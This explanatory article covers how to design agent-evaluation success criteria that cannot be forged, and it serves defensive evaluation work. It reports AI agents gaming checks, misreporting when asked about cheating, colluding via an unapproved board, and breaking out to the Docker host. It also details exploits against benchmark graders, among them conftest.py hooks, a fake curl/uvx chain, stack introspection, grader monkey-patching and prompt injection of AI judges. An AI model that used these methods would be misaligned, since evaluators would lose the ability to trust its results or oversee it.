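# Designing success criteria that AI agents cannot fake in evaluations

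## What makes a success criterion unforgeable

In AI agent evaluations, a success criterion is the condition an attempt at a task must meet to count as a success. An agent is an AI model that uses tools, like a command line or a web browser, to complete tasks such as repairing a program, booking a flight or looking for a security hole in a server. AI companies, their customers and government institutes run agents through large sets of these tasks and use the pass rates to compare models and judge what the models can do. A program usually checks each attempt, and agents have repeatedly passed these checks without doing the task, for instance by editing the tests or looking up the answers.

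In an evaluation, the agent works on its task in an environment, meaning the machine or machines whose files, programs and network connections it can use. The grader is the program, model or person that decides whether the attempt succeeded, and its decision is the verdict. The harness is the software that runs the agent, its environment and the grader. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (2026) also separates the transcript, the full record of an attempt, from the outcome, the final state of the environment. A flight-booking agent may end its transcript by saying it booked the flight, but the outcome is whether the database holds a reservation.

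A grader can rarely check directly whether an agent achieved the goal, so the evaluator picks a condition that a program can check as a proxy. An agent can meet that condition without achieving the goal, or achieve the goal without meeting the condition. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) describe two conditions that an ideal benchmark (a standard set of tasks with graders) would meet. An agent should be able to solve a task if and only if it has the capability that the benchmark targets, and the grader should return a pass if and only if the agent solved the task. They examined ten popular benchmarks and found that seven had flaws relating to the first condition and seven had flaws relating to the second.

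Often the grader simply leaves part of the work unchecked. *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* (2026) notes that a score reflects only the properties the grader checks. If the work consists of a script and the state of the system after it runs, but the grader checks only that the script runs, the score is no evidence about the state.

### A shop with a lost database

Suppose an evaluator builds a shop on a virtual machine, with a database server and an ordering service for customers, then backs up the shop's orders and wipes them from the database. The agent gets administrator rights on the machine and is told to restore the orders from the backup, bring the ordering service back up, and then write the service's state and the number of orders in the database to a status file. The grader opens the status file and passes the attempt if it contains the word "running" and the number 10,000.

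This grader is naive, but real ones are not much better. In *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026), agents repair live business applications, including an online-shop platform. The paper notes that one earlier benchmark counts an incident as resolved once its alert clears, and another does so if every service is running afterwards. It warns that a health check can pass on a broken system.

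### Four sources of false passes

A false pass is a passing verdict on an attempt that did not achieve the goal. The shop's grader can issue one for four reasons.

The agent may guess the answer. Whoever generated the test data chose a round number of orders, so an agent that never opens the backup could guess 10,000. The word "running" is even easier to guess. Zhu and colleagues advise evaluators to make the expected answer too complex to guess and to make sure that an agent cannot pass by listing every possible answer.

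An agent may get the answer from a leak. If the evaluator left the grading script on the virtual machine, the agent can open it and copy the expected answer. The agent must not obtain the hidden data, which consists of expected answers, unreleased test cases and random seeds. Answers can also leak from outside the machine. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* (Hamin and Edelman, 2025), a report from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, uses the term "solution contamination" for any access to information that improperly reveals the solution. Its examples include agents that searched the internet for walkthroughs.

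A forgery is a false pass that the agent obtains by fabricating evidence or interfering with the grading. In the shop, the agent could write "running" while the service is down. It could also pass without knowing the count by editing the grading script to accept any number, or by replacing the program the script uses to open the file. These forgeries are possible because the grader relies on things on the agent's side of the trust boundary, the line between what the agent can influence and what the grader may rely on. The status file, the script and the tools the script calls are all on the agent's side.

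The last way to meet the criterion without achieving the goal involves no fakery. Say the agent restores the orders table from the backup but leaves out the customers and payments tables. It starts the ordering service, which runs, and counts 10,000 orders. Both entries in the status file are true, but no customer can complete a purchase. A check that runs correctly but accepts work that does not achieve the goal is a weak test. *InfraBench* (2026), a benchmark of infrastructure repairs, gives some idea of how much can be missed by checking only that a system works. Checks that the system worked passed 91.5% of the time, checks that the repair lasted passed 80.9%, and checks that the agent had cleaned up after itself passed 38.9%. The comparison is rough because the three groups of checks cover different tasks and the cleanup figure comes from only two tasks.

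Weak tests also let honest mistakes through, because a grader that relies on the agent's own report will accept them. Such mistakes are common. On the twelve Incident-Arena tasks with more than one fault, agents carried out only part of the reference repair in 595 attempts and declared the job complete in 549 of them. The shop's grader would have passed all 549. Incident-Arena's grader passed only 15 of the 595, because it sends fresh traffic through the system after the agent has finished, checks that the repair survives a restart or a repeat of the trigger, and confirms that protected data are intact.

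Other papers classify these flaws differently. Hamin and Edelman have only one category besides contamination, "grader gaming", which covers both forgery and weak tests. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts the flaws behind known incidents into eight classes. One of them, answers shipped with the test, is a leak. Four concern forgery: a shared environment for agent and grader, a grader that executes the agent's data, an AI judge that obeys instructions hidden in the agent's output, and trust in output that the agent can influence. Two more, weak string matching and gaps in the evaluation logic, make tests weak and answers easy to guess. The last, excessive permissions, makes leaks and forgeries easier. Forgery and weak tests are worth separating because they need different remedies. Moving the grader to another machine, for example, would stop the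 agent from editing the script but would do nothing about the missing customers.

### The bound

If these four sources are the only ones, then

P(false pass) ≤ P(guess) + P(leak) + P(forgery) + P(other route)

Each term on the right is the probability, for a given agent, task and set-up, that an attempt passes in that way without achieving the goal. The inequality holds because the probability of at least one of several events never exceeds the sum of their probabilities, even if the events overlap or depend on each other. For example, an agent that reads half of the answer and guesses the rest counts under two terms, which makes the bound looser but still valid.

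Only the first term, the chance of a correct guess, is easy to calculate. If the evaluator draws a value evenly from N possibilities and the agent has k tries, a guess succeeds with probability at most k/N, where every value the agent lists in its answer counts as a try. A long random value makes this probability negligible. No such formula exists for leaks and forgeries, so evaluators have to argue from the design that the agent cannot reach the hidden data or the grading, and then attack the design to test that argument. The chance of another route depends on how much of the goal the criterion leaves unchecked and how often agents end up in the unchecked part.

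Because the terms add, the bound is at least as large as its largest term. If an agent finds and copies the expected answer in one attempt out of ten, the bound is no better than 10%, however long the answer is. Even a small bound can spoil a measurement when honest successes are rare. With a false-pass probability of 2%, about one pass in 26 is false on a task that the agent really solves half the time, but half of the passes are false on a task that it really solves 2% of the time. This matters because evaluators often most want to know about the hardest tasks.

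The bound also assumes that the grader works as its author intended. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) describes a grader that did not. It reset the database and replayed the reference solution to work out the correct final state, but never restored the agent's version. Anything that read the database afterwards therefore got the reference solution's results instead of the agent's. The error required no action by the agent, and neither isolation nor secrecy would have prevented it, so graders need their own tests.

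### Unforgeable against whom

A criterion is unforgeable when an agent has no practical way to produce the required evidence except by making it true. Whether a criterion meets this standard depends on the agent. If the evaluator gives the agent an ordinary user account and has a monitoring program write the status file from a separate account, the agent must defeat the operating system's access controls to forge the file. If the same agent also has an administrator's password, the file is again worthless as evidence, even though the criterion hasn't changed. A criterion can also be unforgeable but weak. For example, the monitor could accurately record that a shop's service was running and had received 10,000 orders, even if the shop had no customers.

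A claim that a criterion is unforgeable needs to state its assumptions. *Who Grades the Agent?* (Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues, 2026) treats the benchmarking of agents as "adversarial measurement", in which what is being measured can tamper with the instrument. The paper's grading framework, SplitBench, has a severe threat model. The agent may know everything about the grading except the hidden data and any randomness in the test inputs, and it may misuse every network connection its environment permits. It can also act after it has finished working, because grading often means running code the agent wrote, and that code can take over the machine it runs on. The threat model assumes that containers and virtual machines keep the agent contained and that the benchmark's authors are trustworthy. It excludes answers that are already public and acceptance conditions that are too weak, and it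 counts lucky guesses as a result of weak conditions.

If an evaluator assumes that an agent would never look for the grading script, the verdict depends on the agent's restraint as well as its skill. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that a score supports a claim about a capability only when success requires that capability. The paper grants that an exposed answer file does not invalidate a run in which the agent never used it. But someone then has to establish, for each run, that the agent did not use the file.

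None of this requires a judgement about the agent's intent. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, defines cheating as an out-of-scope or forbidden action that serves a shortcut, and applies the label without necessarily implying deceptive intent. Hamin and Edelman say a model cheats when it exploits a gap between what a task should measure and how the evaluator implemented it. The accompanying background page from NIST, the centre's parent agency, adds that what matters for validity is whether the model violated the evaluator's intent, regardless of its own. Hamin and Edelman's definition is more useful here because an agent can break a rule and gain nothing, and, as Shao and colleagues observe, ordinary searching, caching or reading of files can comply with every rule and still ruin the measurement. In an extreme case, Zhu and colleagues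 ran an agent that returned only empty responses on the airline tasks of τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark. It passed 38% of them because some of the requests were deliberately impossible and the grader counted an empty response as a correct refusal.

### The opposite error

A grader that fails every attempt never issues a false pass, but it is useless. The bound does not cover the rejection of honest work, which is common enough to distort results by itself. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) re-examined 150 attempts that five benchmarks had marked as failures and judged 15.3% of the verdicts wrong. In 10.7% of cases the agent had done the task, and in 4.7% the task was broken. For *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026), OpenAI audited 27.6% of the problems in that set of software repairs, chosen because models often failed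 them. At least 59.4% of the audited problems, or about a sixth of the whole set, had tests that reject correct solutions. Anthropic reports that one of its models went from 42% to 95% on the CORE-Bench benchmark after researchers fixed the grading and the tasks and gave the model a less restrictive harness. Among other things, the old grader had rejected 96.12 where it expected 96.124991….

Efforts to prevent false passes can easily cause more correct work to fail. The shop's evaluator might require database files that match the original shop's byte for byte. That would catch the missing customers, but it would also fail an agent that restored every row correctly with a different tool, because the same rows can be arranged differently on disk. A better criterion checks more of what the shop needs while leaving the agent free to choose its method.

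Evaluators can use several devices to make a success criterion unforgeable. A canary secret, or flag, is an unpredictable value that the agent should be able to find only by completing the task, such as a random code in a backed-up order that the ordering service will display once it works again. A privileged witness is an observer with access that the agent lacks, such as a separate machine that buys something from the revived shop and then checks the database for the order. An out-of-band log records events through a channel the agent cannot alter, so even an agent with full control of the shop's machine cannot erase or change the record of what it did there.

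## How agents have passed without doing the task

Some evaluators have found false passes by searching the records of ordinary test runs, where agents had cheated without being told to. Others have attacked benchmarks to find out what score an agent could get without doing any of the work. Searching records can't reveal a weakness that no agent has used yet. An attack can, but it doesn't show that an agent would exploit the weakness unprompted.

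The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) built an AI tool to search transcripts of its past evaluations for cheating, and people then checked every case of successful cheating the tool reported. CAISI's counts are lower bounds because the tool may have missed some cases.

Wang and colleagues at UC Berkeley built BenchJack, a tool that uses a coding agent to find ways to cheat on benchmarks. The agent reads a benchmark's source code to learn how the grading works, looks for flaws and writes an exploit, which it runs and improves until it can't raise the score any further. The exploit must go through the benchmark's normal entry point and may use only information and actions available to a model during a real evaluation. BenchJack found 219 flaws in ten popular benchmarks, and on nine of them its exploits earned near-perfect scores without solving a single task.

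### Answers within reach

SWE-bench gives an agent a copy of a real software project from before its developers fixed a particular bug, and asks the agent to fix it. Agents could find later changes in the project's git history, which records every change, although the evaluator assumes that the copy contains nothing from after that point. *Fake Scores, Real Consequences*, a write-up of an audit of 13 benchmarks, reports that the coding model IQuest-Coder-V1, which had a claimed score of 81.4%, copied the answer from the git history in 24.4% of its runs, and that its corrected score was 76.2%. The drop of only about five points suggests that the model could solve most of those tasks without the history, but nobody could have known that from the original result. CAISI also caught Claude Opus 4 looking at later changes on this benchmark, though never at the fix for the bug it was working on.

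Agents can also read the answer from the grader's memory. In June 2025 METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, published examples of cheating by OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. One of the techniques, stack introspection, takes the answer from the call stack, which lists the functions a program has started but not yet finished, along with their variables. If a scorer works out the correct answer before it calls the agent's function, the function can find that answer in the stack and return it, so the scorer compares the answer with itself.

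Hiding an answer doesn't help if the agent can work it out from public material. MLE-bench takes its tasks from Kaggle, a site that hosts machine-learning competitions. For each competition, it splits a public dataset into training and test parts and keeps the test labels in a folder that the agent isn't supposed to open. BenchJack's exploit works without opening that folder. It reads the script that made the split, downloads the original data from Kaggle and repeats the split with the same random seed, which the script fixes at zero. This recovered the labels and gave perfect predictions in 74 of 75 competitions.

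On WebArena, which tests agents on websites, the exploit opens the answer file in the browser. This works because the benchmark keeps its reference answers on the machine where the agent's browser runs, and the browser can open local files as well as web pages. BenchJack passed all 812 tasks, but that figure is somewhat inflated because some tasks use an AI judge, which an agent under evaluation wouldn't normally control. The program that BenchJack substituted for the agent's model also received the judge's requests and returned favourable verdicts.

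CAISI made a similar mistake with Cybench, a set of 40 challenges from hacking competitions in which the agent proves its success by submitting a flag. Someone had accidentally left one of the flags in a task's configuration file, and agents found it.

### Reports accepted unchecked

FrontierSWE is a set of 17 programming tasks, each of which gives an agent up to 20 hours. When the agent finishes, a checking program runs in the same environment and writes a score to a file, which the harness then reads. The agent can also write to that file. BenchJack's exploit writes the maximum score there before the checking program starts, so the harness reads that score if the program crashes early. The exploit also replaces the Python interpreter that runs the checking program with a wrapper that writes the maximum score again, in case the program does not crash. The exploit received full marks on all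 17 tasks.

OSWorld has the same problem in a less obvious form. Its agents operate a desktop computer inside a virtual machine, and the grader runs outside it. But for about 300 of the 369 tasks, the grader relies on a file or command output that it retrieves from the virtual machine, so running outside doesn't make that evidence more reliable. An agent that controls the virtual machine can write the expected file without doing the work that should have produced it.

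Evaluators also can't rely on asking an agent whether it cheated. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) asked this of models that had attempted to cheat on its hacking evaluations. The models didn't consistently admit what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Some may have sincerely misunderstood the rules, but an evaluator who relied on their answers would still have been misled.

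### Checks the agent could alter

METR's examples also include monkey-patching, or replacing part of a program while it is running. If the agent's code runs in the same process as the grader, it can replace the grading function with one that always returns a pass. *Fake Scores, Real Consequences* describes a working exploit of this kind against the research tasks in the Frontier-CS benchmark. The submitted code climbs the call stack until it finds the grader, replaces the scoring function and gets 100 out of 100 without containing any solution.

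A more obvious approach is to edit the tests. CAISI found that all five models it ran on SWE-bench Verified did this on at least one task, and o4-mini did it most often, eight times. None of these edits worked, because the harness restores the official test files before grading. o3 also tried, and failed, to make the tests import a newer version of the library in which the developers had already fixed the bug. It did this by adding a file called sitecustomize.py, which Python loads automatically when it starts.

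BenchJack's exploit for the same benchmark is close to what o3 tried, but it works. It relies on pytest, the program that runs the tests for many Python projects. When pytest starts, it looks for files named conftest.py, which developers use for settings and for hooks, small functions that run at set points during testing. The attack goes like this:

1. The agent ignores the bug and submits a change that adds a nine-line conftest.py to the project's top folder.
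2. The harness applies the change in a container, an isolated environment on a shared machine, and restores the official test files. It doesn't remove new files, so conftest.py survives.
3. pytest starts and loads conftest.py along with the real tests.
4. After each test, the hook in conftest.py changes the recorded outcome to "passed".
5. The harness reads the results from pytest's output and marks the task as solved.

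The same nine lines passed all 500 tasks. The benchmark's designers tried to prevent tampering by restoring the test files, but they didn't protect the program that runs the tests. Once pytest had loaded a file written by the agent, pytest's output was no more reliable than the agent's own report.

Terminal-Bench, which tests agents on command-line work, keeps its tests away from the agent by copying them into the container only after the agent has finished. The harness runs them from a separate administrator session, but the container still has every change the agent made. The testing script first uses curl, a standard download tool, to fetch the installer for uv, a Python package manager. The installer provides a command, uvx, which the script uses to run pytest.

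BenchJack's exploit replaces curl while the agent is still working. When the testing script uses curl to download the uv installer, it gets a fake one, which installs a fake uvx. When the script then uses uvx to run pytest, the fake uvx records a passing score, prints made-up test results and exits without an error, so the real tests never run. The agent never sees or touches a test, because it needs to control only one program in the chain the grader depends on. The exploit passed every task on which Wang and colleagues tried it.

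### State shared between test cases

In AgentBench's database tasks, one answer can change how later cases are graded, even though evaluators usually treat each case as an independent measurement. If an answer starts and ends with square brackets, the grader treats it as a list and runs it as Python code. BenchJack submitted code that replaced the grader's comparison function with one that always returns true. The same process grades the cases that follow, so this single answer made all 300 cases in that part of the benchmark pass.

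NetArena, a benchmark about managing computer networks, had a similar weakness. Wang and colleagues patched it to undo any tampering with the grader's own functions, but BenchJack then changed a function in a graph library. The agent's code and the grader shared one copy of that library, so after the first question, every comparison of two networks came out as a match.

Data can leak between runs without any tampering. KernelBench tasks require fast programs for graphics processors, and the benchmark checks each program's output against that of a reference program. According to *Fake Scores, Real Consequences*, a submission can request a block of memory and return it unfilled. If the block still contains the reference program's output, the submission gets full marks without computing anything. A programmer could do this by accident.

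### Effects with more than one cause

Some graders in CAISI's records passed agents for effects that were real but didn't show that the agents had done the task. CVE-Bench asks an agent to exploit a specific known vulnerability in a server, and the grader checks the server for an effect, such as a new file or a crash. In one task, GPT-4o was supposed to write a request that would trap the server in an endless loop. Instead, it sent the server an endless stream of random data until the server stopped responding. The outage was real, but it was not evidence that GPT-4o could exploit the vulnerability.

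CAISI found that five models (GPT-4o, o1, o3, o4-mini and Claude Opus 4) successfully used shortcuts of this kind on its own 15-task version of CVE-Bench. Several models found the same loopholes in the same tasks. The tests were weak enough that passing them didn't take much ingenuity.

o4-mini did something comparable on five SWE-bench Verified tasks. In one of them a check in the code failed when certain keys and values overlapped. The bug report suggested removing the duplicates, but o4-mini disabled the check. The tests passed, and anyone using the software would still have had the duplicates.

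One Terminal-Bench task asks for a financial calculation written in C. The tests check that the C functions exist but never call them. They call a Python wrapper to test correctness and speed. *Fake Scores, Real Consequences* reports that a submission passed with C functions that always return zero, because the wrapper did the calculation with an existing Python library.

### Network access

Evaluators often have a good reason to give an agent internet access, but agents have used it to look up solutions. CAISI allowed it on SWE-bench Verified so that agents could install the software their tasks required. On two tasks, o3 used that access to read a newer version of the library it was repairing and see how the developers had fixed the bug. On Cybench, CAISI found three instances of GPT-5 solving a challenge with solutions that past competitors had published online, and one instance of o3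 doing so. In one of the GPT-5 instances, the model downloaded a competitor's write-up, searched it for text in the format of a flag and submitted what it found.

These numbers are small, but looking up answers can have a large effect when they are easy to find. CAISI's *Background* cites the evaluation company Scale AI, which found models with search tools looking up benchmark answers. When Scale AI blocked access to Hugging Face, a site that hosts many benchmarks, performance fell by about 15%.

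An agent on a network may also be able to reach the systems that run the evaluation. OpenAI described the best-known early example in September 2024, from a run of its o1-preview model on a capture-the-flag challenge, the same type of task as in Cybench. The target server had failed to start. The model scanned the network and found an open control interface on the host machine for Docker, the software that runs its containers. It used the interface to start a new copy of the target with a command that printed the flag. By current standards this was a simple exploit of a careless set-up, but it showed that an agent could get a flag without attacking the target.

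In a more aggressive case from 2026, AISI reports that a persistent model wrote and ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems. The attempt set off a security alert and failed.

In both cases a fault had made the task impossible to solve as intended. This may partly explain why the agents passed without doing the task, since researchers from Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic found that some leading models cheated in most cases on deliberately impossible benchmarks. Evaluators should therefore expect broken tasks to produce false passes as well as false failures.

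### Which flaws do the most damage

Wang and colleagues' eight flaw classes describe the same failures from the benchmark designer's side. The audit found examples of each.

| Flaw class | Example from the audit |
|---|---|
| Isolation failure | SkillsBench gives the agent administrator rights in the container where the tests later run. |
| Answers shipped with the test | NetArena's public code repository contains 5,000 questions with their answers. |
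| Remote code execution into the evaluator | OSWorld's grader reads a setting from the agent's virtual machine and runs it as Python code. |
| Prompt injection of an AI judge | WebArena pastes the agent's answer into the judge's instructions with nothing to separate the two. |
| Weak string matching | On many WebArena tasks, an answer that lists every number from 0 to 999 plus "yes" and "no" contains the expected answer. |
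| Evaluation logic gaps | OSWorld passes an agent on 30 tasks if it simply declares them impossible. |
| Trusting untrusted output | SWE-bench Pro searches the test output for the word "PASSED", which the agent's code can print. |
| Excessive permissions | AgentBench gives one of its containers control over the host machine's Docker service, which the tasks don't need. |

The number of flaws in a benchmark is a poor measure of how easy it is to cheat. Most of the 219 flaws affect either a single task or every task in a benchmark. One flaw in the shared grading system can make the whole benchmark worthless, even though dozens of single-task bugs may barely change a score. BenchJack's main exploits most often relied on isolation failures and trust in untrusted output, because these flaws can be exploited on every task without knowing what the task is. Excessive permissions seldom break a benchmark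 by themselves, but in AgentBench they would let an agent that gets its code into the grader take over the host machine.

The audit measures what a grader will accept from a determined attacker who has read its source code. Because an exploit can get a near-perfect score on SWE-bench Verified, nobody can tell from ordinary models' published scores alone whether any of them are fake, though the audit doesn't show that they are.

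### How often agents cheat

Agents attempt to cheat far more often than they succeed. CAISI found that all 14 of the models in its Cybench records tried to guess a flag on at least one task, and some did so in most of their attempts, but no guess was right. On CVE-Bench, several models weakened a local copy of the target's source code, apparently to change the version on the remote server, which stayed the same. Only false passes distort a benchmark score, so counting attempts would greatly overstate the distortion.

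Hamin and Edelman report that cheating led to a successful solution in 0.3% of CAISI's logs on Cybench and 4.8% on CVE-Bench. On SWE-bench Verified, the share was 0.1% for looking up newer code and 0.2% for gaming the tests. Other evaluators have found much higher rates. Wang and colleagues cite METR as finding that o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheated in more than 30% of runs, though they don't say on which tasks. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, found cheating in 37.1% of passes on a set of hacking tasks. These figures have different denominators and come from different models and set-ups, so they can't establish a trend. On AISI's own hacking evaluations, every model it compared attempted to cheat at least some of the time, and AISI found no clear relationship between a model's capability and how often it tried. AISI suspects that the details of a model's training matter more.

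The broadest comparison of current models is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. It reports the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. Google's older Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest rate, 62.8% (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*).

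The 25 scenarios are ordinary tasks in 11 environments, and Gray Swan runs each variant five times. A run counts as cheating if the agent tampers with the scorer, reaches the goal in a way that undermines it, or crosses a boundary it should have respected. In one scenario, an agent has to free up space in storage shared by several teams. One agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report. That is bad behaviour, but it has little to do with fooling a grader. Gray Swan's rates therefore describe how an agent tends to behave, not how likely a false pass is on any particular benchmark.

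The averaging also hides where the cheating happens. A model that cheated every time in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 4%. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both score 4.1%, which could reflect cheating that is concentrated like this or spread across scenarios. If it is concentrated in one scenario, an evaluator whose tasks resemble that scenario would see far more of it. The estimates are imprecise, with a confidence interval for Opus 5.5 that runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. Small differences near the top of the ranking therefore mean little, although the gap between 0.8% and 62.8% is too large to be noise.

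Cheating rates for agents working alone may not hold for agents working together. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six frontier models. The agents learned that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, and 33% of them cheated in the first round, before they could see any teammate's work. Of the agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. Rejecting a cheat offered little protection, since 34% of agents still cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected a teammate's attempt. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that agents also cooperated to cheat outside an experiment. In July 2026,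 OpenAI agents used an unapproved message board to work together on fooling the automated scorer of ExploitGym, a hacking benchmark.

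## Keeping the grader and the answers out of the agent's reach

An evaluator can store the grading script and the expected answers on a machine that the agent cannot reach. For some tasks, the grading needs almost no other protection. In Terminal-Bench's chess-best-move task, the agent must find the winning moves in a picture of a chessboard and write them to a file, which a grader can read without running anything. Most programming tasks are harder to grade safely because checking whether a program works usually means running it, often in the same environment as the tests. The conftest.py exploit against SWE-bench took effect only when the tests ran.

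### Precedents in computer security

In 1975, Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder published design principles for protecting information in computer systems. Under the principle of least privilege, every program and every user should have only the access that the job requires. Under open design, a system should stay secure even if attackers know how it works, as long as they lack a few secrets, such as passwords. Privilege separation puts least privilege into practice by splitting a system into parts with different access. OpenSSH, a program for logging in to remote machines, uses a process with almost no privileges to handle messages from users who have not logged in, while a small separate process checks their passwords. An attacker who takes over the exposed process still has to get past the other one. In grading, the exposed part is whatever runs the agent's code.

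Organisers of programming contests have dealt with hostile code for decades, because their graders compile and run whatever contestants submit. *Security of Programming Contest Systems* (Forišek, 2006) describes a submission that produced no output but created a program called fc, the name of the tool the grader used to compare a contestant's output with the correct output. The grader then ran the fake fc, which copied the correct output into the contestant's file, reported no differences and deleted itself. BenchJack's fake curl on Terminal-Bench is a longer version of the same trick. Forišek advised organisers to keep most restricted material, such as correct outputs, off the machine that runs the submissions.

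The International Olympiad in Informatics, a contest for secondary-school students, made the problem worse in 2010 when it began to run the contestant's code and part of the grader in a single process. *Security of Grading Systems* (Mareš, 2021) illustrates the risk with a guessing game. The grader picks a secret number up to a million, and the contestant's code may ask at most 20 times whether the number is below some value. The code can clone the whole process, ask its question in the clone, send the answer back and shut the clone down. The counter in the original process doesn't go up, so the code can ask unlimited questions. The organisers had given the grader's internal functions obscure names and made it mark its output with a secret string, but some contestants still cheated.

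Mareš concludes that nobody can secure a boundary between two such programs inside one process. He recommends running all untrusted code in a sandbox, checking its results outside, and connecting the two sides through a narrow, well-defined interface. The sandbox has to cover compilation too, because a C++ program can make the compiler copy any file it can read into the finished program. Feedback also needs limits. If a contest reports the time and memory used on each hidden test case, a submission can leak roughly 13 bits about each case by deliberately varying both. An evaluator who lets an agent submit repeatedly and see its scores opens the same kind of channel.

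Containers and virtual machines don't guarantee that the grader and the answers are out of the agent's reach. Gast, Felix and colleagues examined 11 systems that university courses, including some computer security courses, used to test students' code in 2023 and 2024 (*Real-World Study of the Security of Educational Test Systems*). They found ways to compromise all 11, even though most ran the code in containers or virtual machines, as earlier guidance recommended, and one did its checking in a different container from the student's code.

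Agents are harder to grade than contestants, who submit one program, because an agent may leave behind an environment in which it has changed settings, tools and libraries as well as the code it was supposed to write.

### What existing harnesses separate

Houlamy and colleagues compared several harnesses that run the agent's code to grade it. The harnesses include AISI's Inspect; METR's Task Standard, a format for writing and running tasks; SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs; and Harbor, the framework behind Terminal-Bench and DeepSWE (a benchmark of long programming tasks).

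| Harness | Where the agent's code runs during grading | Where the verdict comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect | Usually the sandbox in which the agent worked | A scorer outside the sandbox, using results from inside it |
| SWE-bench harness | A fresh container with the agent's changes added | The log that the tests print |
| METR's Task Standard | The agent's container | Scoring code in the same container, under another user account |
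| SWE-Lancer | The agent's machine | Tests on that machine |
| Harbor, shared verifier (Terminal-Bench 2.0) | The agent's container | Tests in that container |
| Harbor, separate verifier (DeepSWE v1.1) | A separate environment with the agent's changes added | Tests in that environment |

The harnesses differ a good deal in how much they separate the agent from the grader, but in each of them the agent's code can affect the evidence the grader uses. Inspect's scorer, for example, is safe from tampering, but if it runs the tests in the agent's sandbox, it relies on the tools and files the agent left there. The SWE-bench harness's developers wrote in a code comment that an agent's changes can print fake passing lines. The harness catches these only if the test command also exits with an error.

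Harbor has been moving towards separating the tests more from the agent. In May 2026, it gave task authors the option of running the tests in a separate sandbox (Harbor, 2026). The task author lists the files to copy across, and nothing else reaches the tests, not even programs the agent left running. Harbor's *environment variables* page lists the separate verifier as the default.

### Why a clean container is not enough

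Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, measured how much it helps to run the tests in a separate container. For each of 102 Terminal-Bench tasks, they ran the reference solution to see which files it changed. They then copied only the files a solution might need into a clean container, which usually meant the whole working folder and a few others.

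Next, they tried to repair whatever weaknesses remained. One AI agent read the grader's code and looked for a way to cheat, and another fixed the grader or shortened the list of files to copy. The two took turns for up to 15 rounds. Both used GPT-5.6-Luna, a weaker model than those that attacked the finished graders. These are the shares of attempts in which one of the stronger models, Claude Opus 5, passed by cheating:

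| What the attacker knew | Shared container | Separate container | Separate container after repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hints | 69.9% | 30.1% | 12.1% |
| Publicly documented exploits | 95.4% | 18.3% | 5.2% |
| The grader's code | 99.3% | 96.1% | 63.1% |

Separation stopped most of the well-known exploits, but it did almost nothing against an attacker who had read the grader's code. GPT-5.6-Sol, another attacker, succeeded more often after separation when it had the grader's code, in 89.9% of attempts compared with 82.4% before. On KernelBench, separation cut Opus 5's success rate without hints from 93.1% to 3.1%, but its success rate with the code fell only from 98.1% to 92.5%.

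One task, a fix to the astronomy library Astropy, shows what an attacker can do inside a clean container. The harness copied the agent's whole working folder, so the agent's own tests could replace the real ones. The repairing agent responded by copying only the file that needed the fix and adding its own tests. The attacker then used that file to replace the results-comparison function with one that did nothing. When the repairing agent wrote a new comparison function, the attacker's code traced which function had called it and overwrote the new one too. Later attacks made up answers for the test cases, skipped tests or ended the program early. After all the repairs, Opus 5 failed in each of its three attempts on this task.

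The repairs were much less useful without separation. When Zeng and colleagues ran the same process in a shared container, Opus 5 still succeeded in 92.8% of its attempts to cheat with the grader's code. Even with separation, progress was slow after the first few rounds. Opus 5's cheating succeeded 76.8% of the time after two rounds, 67.0% after ten and 63.1% after fifteen. Repairs can also make a grader too strict, so Zeng and colleagues reviewed each repair, checked that the grader still accepted known good solutions, and had an agent solve the task afresh. When Opus 5 tried to do the tasks properly, it passed 91.2% of the time with these checks and 71.2% without them.

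The remaining 63% includes passes through weak tests as well as forgeries, because Zeng and colleagues counted any pass that an AI judge considered illegitimate. But part of the problem is that the verdict still comes from the container where the agent's code runs. As Houlamy and colleagues argue, a stronger sandbox wouldn't fix this, because code can rewrite a test result using access that the evaluator has given it, without breaking out of the sandbox.

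### Judging values instead of test reports

SplitBench, which Houlamy and colleagues released in November 2026, runs the agent's code in one place and judges the results in another. The expected answers never enter the place where the code runs.

One of its tasks, from DeepSWE, concerns a small scripting language called ABS. The agent has to change the interpreter, the program that runs ABS code, so that programmers can take every second or third character of a string. The expression "abcdef"[::2] should then give "ace". In the original benchmark, a single test file contains the expression, the answer "ace" and the code that compares them, and the agent's code runs alongside it. SplitBench grades the task in these steps:

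1. The agent edits the interpreter in its own environment. It can try out any expressions it likes, but the results don't count towards the verdict.
2. After that environment has shut down, SplitBench compares the interpreter's folder with the original and captures the files that the agent changed. It leaves out test files and compiled programs, and anything outside the folder stays behind, so a fake curl would never reach the grading.
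3. SplitBench copies the captured files onto a clean copy of the original environment, called the baseline, and builds the interpreter there.
4. A trusted program called the Oracle, which runs elsewhere and holds the expected answers, sends a challenge. This is a list of expressions, including "abcdef"[::2], without their results.
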